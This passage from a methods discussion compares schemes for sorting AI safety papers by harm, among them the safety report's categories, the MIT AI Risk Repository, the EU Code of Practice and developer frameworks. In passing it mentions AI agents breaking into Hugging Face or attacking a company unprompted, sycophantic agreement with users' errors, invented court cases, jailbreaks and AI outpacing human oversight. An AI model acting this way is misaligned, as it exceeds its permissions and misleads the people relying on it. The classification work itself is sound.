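| Malicious use | 16 | 9 | 23 |
| Systemic risks | 8 | 5 | 11 |

The ranking is secure, because even the low figure for malfunctions is far above the high figures for the other two categories. The number of papers on malicious use is much less certain than a total of 16 suggests. Still, ranges like these would be a big improvement on the range of 11% to 98% for malfunctions that came from re-sorting Delaney and colleagues' 80 papers by technique alone.

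Because a paper can address more than one harm, the coders should treat each category as a separate yes-or-no decision and calculate kappa for each. Kappa will often look low for rare categories. If each coder marks 4 of 80 papers as being about systemic risks, and 2 of those papers are the same, they agree on 95% of the 80. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47. In a case like this, it is more useful to report that both coders marked two papers and only one coder marked each of another four than to report either statistic.

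### One paper, coded

Google DeepMind's paper on consistency training, by Irpan and colleagues, is a good test because it deals with both sycophancy and jailbreaks. The procedure would record it as follows.

| Field | Entry | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit | One paper | Google DeepMind gets credit for its share of the authors |
| Supporting phrase | "Sycophancy and Jailbreaks" | The title names both problems |
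| First harm | Malfunction: reliability | The model agrees with a user's mistake, such as a wrong sum |
| Second harm | Malicious use: risk not specified | Jailbreaks can serve many crimes, and the paper's bomb example fits none of the four listed kinds |
| Technique | Training for consistent responses | The same method addresses both harms |
| Cross-category | Yes | The two harms belong to different categories |

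The paper adds nothing to either category's low figure and one to each category's high figure. If the coders had to pick a single category, one might pick malfunctions because sycophancy comes first in the title, and the other might pick malicious use because a bomb is more dangerous than an arithmetic error. Their choices would be counted as a disagreement even though neither coder had made a mistake.

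Two people could still disagree about how to sort a paper on sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues discuss sycophancy under human autonomy, so one coder might classify the paper under systemic risks. The proposed rule would put it under reliability instead, because a system that endorses a wrong sum isn't working as intended. If the coder chose systemic risks anyway, the paper would raise the high figure for that category by one and leave the low figure unchanged.

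How often two people would agree overall is unknown. They would probably agree on most papers that name a criminal use, such as those about filters for weapons questions. They would probably agree less often on papers that mention a danger in passing, since even two models with identical instructions applied different standards when judging how much a concern mattered to a paper.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

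A tally could use the categories in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) instead of the safety report's. The repository gathers risks from existing lists and frameworks and classifies them in two ways. Its March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The causal taxonomy labels each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of the three labels has an "other" option for risks that are unclear or fit more than one answer.

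Slattery and colleagues separate who causes a harm from whether they meant to, while the safety report's categories combine the two. They define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and an AI system can pursue a goal. A jailbreak would therefore be classed as human and intentional. The break-in at Hugging Face would be AI and intentional, because OpenAI's agents broke in as a means to an end. A court case invented by an AI system would be AI and unintentional. The safety report puts both AI-caused harms under malfunctions.

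Intent is often hard to code, though. Slattery and colleagues classified 35% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, which leaves about 30% as "other". They were coding descriptions of risks, whose writers had good reason to explain how the harm comes about. Papers about a technique may well be less explicit about intent.

Their domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. It places discrimination outside system failures. It also separates AI that pursues its own goals from AI that isn't capable or robust enough, which is much the same split that the malfunctions category needs.

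It also has subdomains for lack of transparency and for dangerous capabilities, where interpretability papers and dangerous-capability evaluations seem to fit. But the dangerous capabilities subdomain includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and ordinary failures, so readers couldn't tell from that label which of those harms a paper was meant to prevent.

Copyright and single points of failure have no subdomain of their own, although parts of both fit elsewhere. The repository also doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is.

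It also doesn't offer better evidence of agreement. A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing some with the team, and chose the most relevant domain when several applied. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could go under either misinformation or malicious actors. Slattery and colleagues say they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks consistently.

### The EU's Code of Practice

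The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety and security chapter as the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

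The chapter specifies four systemic risks, in the legal sense of the term:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

None of the four belongs mainly to the safety report's own category of systemic risks. The report classifies loss of control as a malfunction, and the other three are mostly malicious use.

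The main benefit for a tally is that the Code separates loss of control from hallucinations and coding errors. It doesn't always separate accidents from attacks, so a laboratory accident and a terrorist plot could both fall under the first risk. The four risks don't include everyday reliability, bias or job losses, but signatories must also look for further risks. The Code's examples of these include discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power.

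The Code has a separate list of "sources" of systemic risk, which includes hallucination, discriminatory bias and a lack of explainability. This list could help with interpretability papers that don't name a harm, because a coder could record that such a paper addresses a lack of explainability without guessing which harm would follow from it.

### Developers' own frameworks

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they watch for and what they will do if a model has them. The 2025 versions shared three main areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can carry out AI research. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so anyone who uses these areas as categories has to pick one version and keep to it, as with the safety report.

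No edition's list of risks has a section on AI that carries out AI research, so the frameworks separate some work that the report's categories would group with other research on loss of control. OpenAI's 2025 framework also distinguishes safeguards against malicious users, such as monitoring and restricted access, from safeguards against a misaligned model, such as containment and oversight. This distinction is close to the report's distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, but it applies to work rather than risks.

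The frameworks mostly leave out everyday reliability, bias and effects on society. *Whose Safety?* mentions two exceptions from other companies. NVIDIA's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and requires an ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use. Strauss and colleagues found that companies' occasional reports on harm similarly deal almost entirely with malicious use and leave out profit-driven uses that might do as much damage.

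Using a developer's framework to measure its work is also a problem because the developer chooses which risks the framework lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying it would handle the issue through other policies. A tally sorted by that framework would no longer show research on persuasion, even if OpenAI did as much of it as before.

### Replacement or addition?

The table applies the schemes to six harms. The assignments are this reference's own. A dash means the harm has no obvious place among a scheme's main headings.

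| Harm | Safety report | MIT domain taxonomy | EU Code's four risks | The three developers' frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to make a pathogen | Malicious use | Malicious actors and misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical weapons |
| Agents attack a company unprompted | Malfunction | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Loss of control or cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
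| A chatbot invents a court case | Malfunction | Misinformation | – | – |
| A hiring tool disadvantages women | Malfunction (2025 edition) | Discrimination and toxicity | – | – |
| Firms hire fewer junior writers | Systemic risk | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | – | – |
| AI improves itself faster than people can oversee it | Malfunction | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Loss of control | AI that carries out AI research |

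Neither the Code's four risks nor the developers' frameworks could replace the safety report's categories, because both leave out half of these harms. The domain taxonomy could replace them, and it would suit a study of bias especially well. But with 24 subdomains and only 80 papers, each subdomain would hold about three papers on average, and moving one or two could change the results.

The most useful addition is the pair of labels for who causes a harm and whether they intend it. The labels would take a coder little extra time, and a reader who disagrees with the rule on intention could use them to re-sort the papers without rereading them. A yes-or-no column for the Code's four risks would show how much of the work concerns the risks its signatories have agreed to assess.
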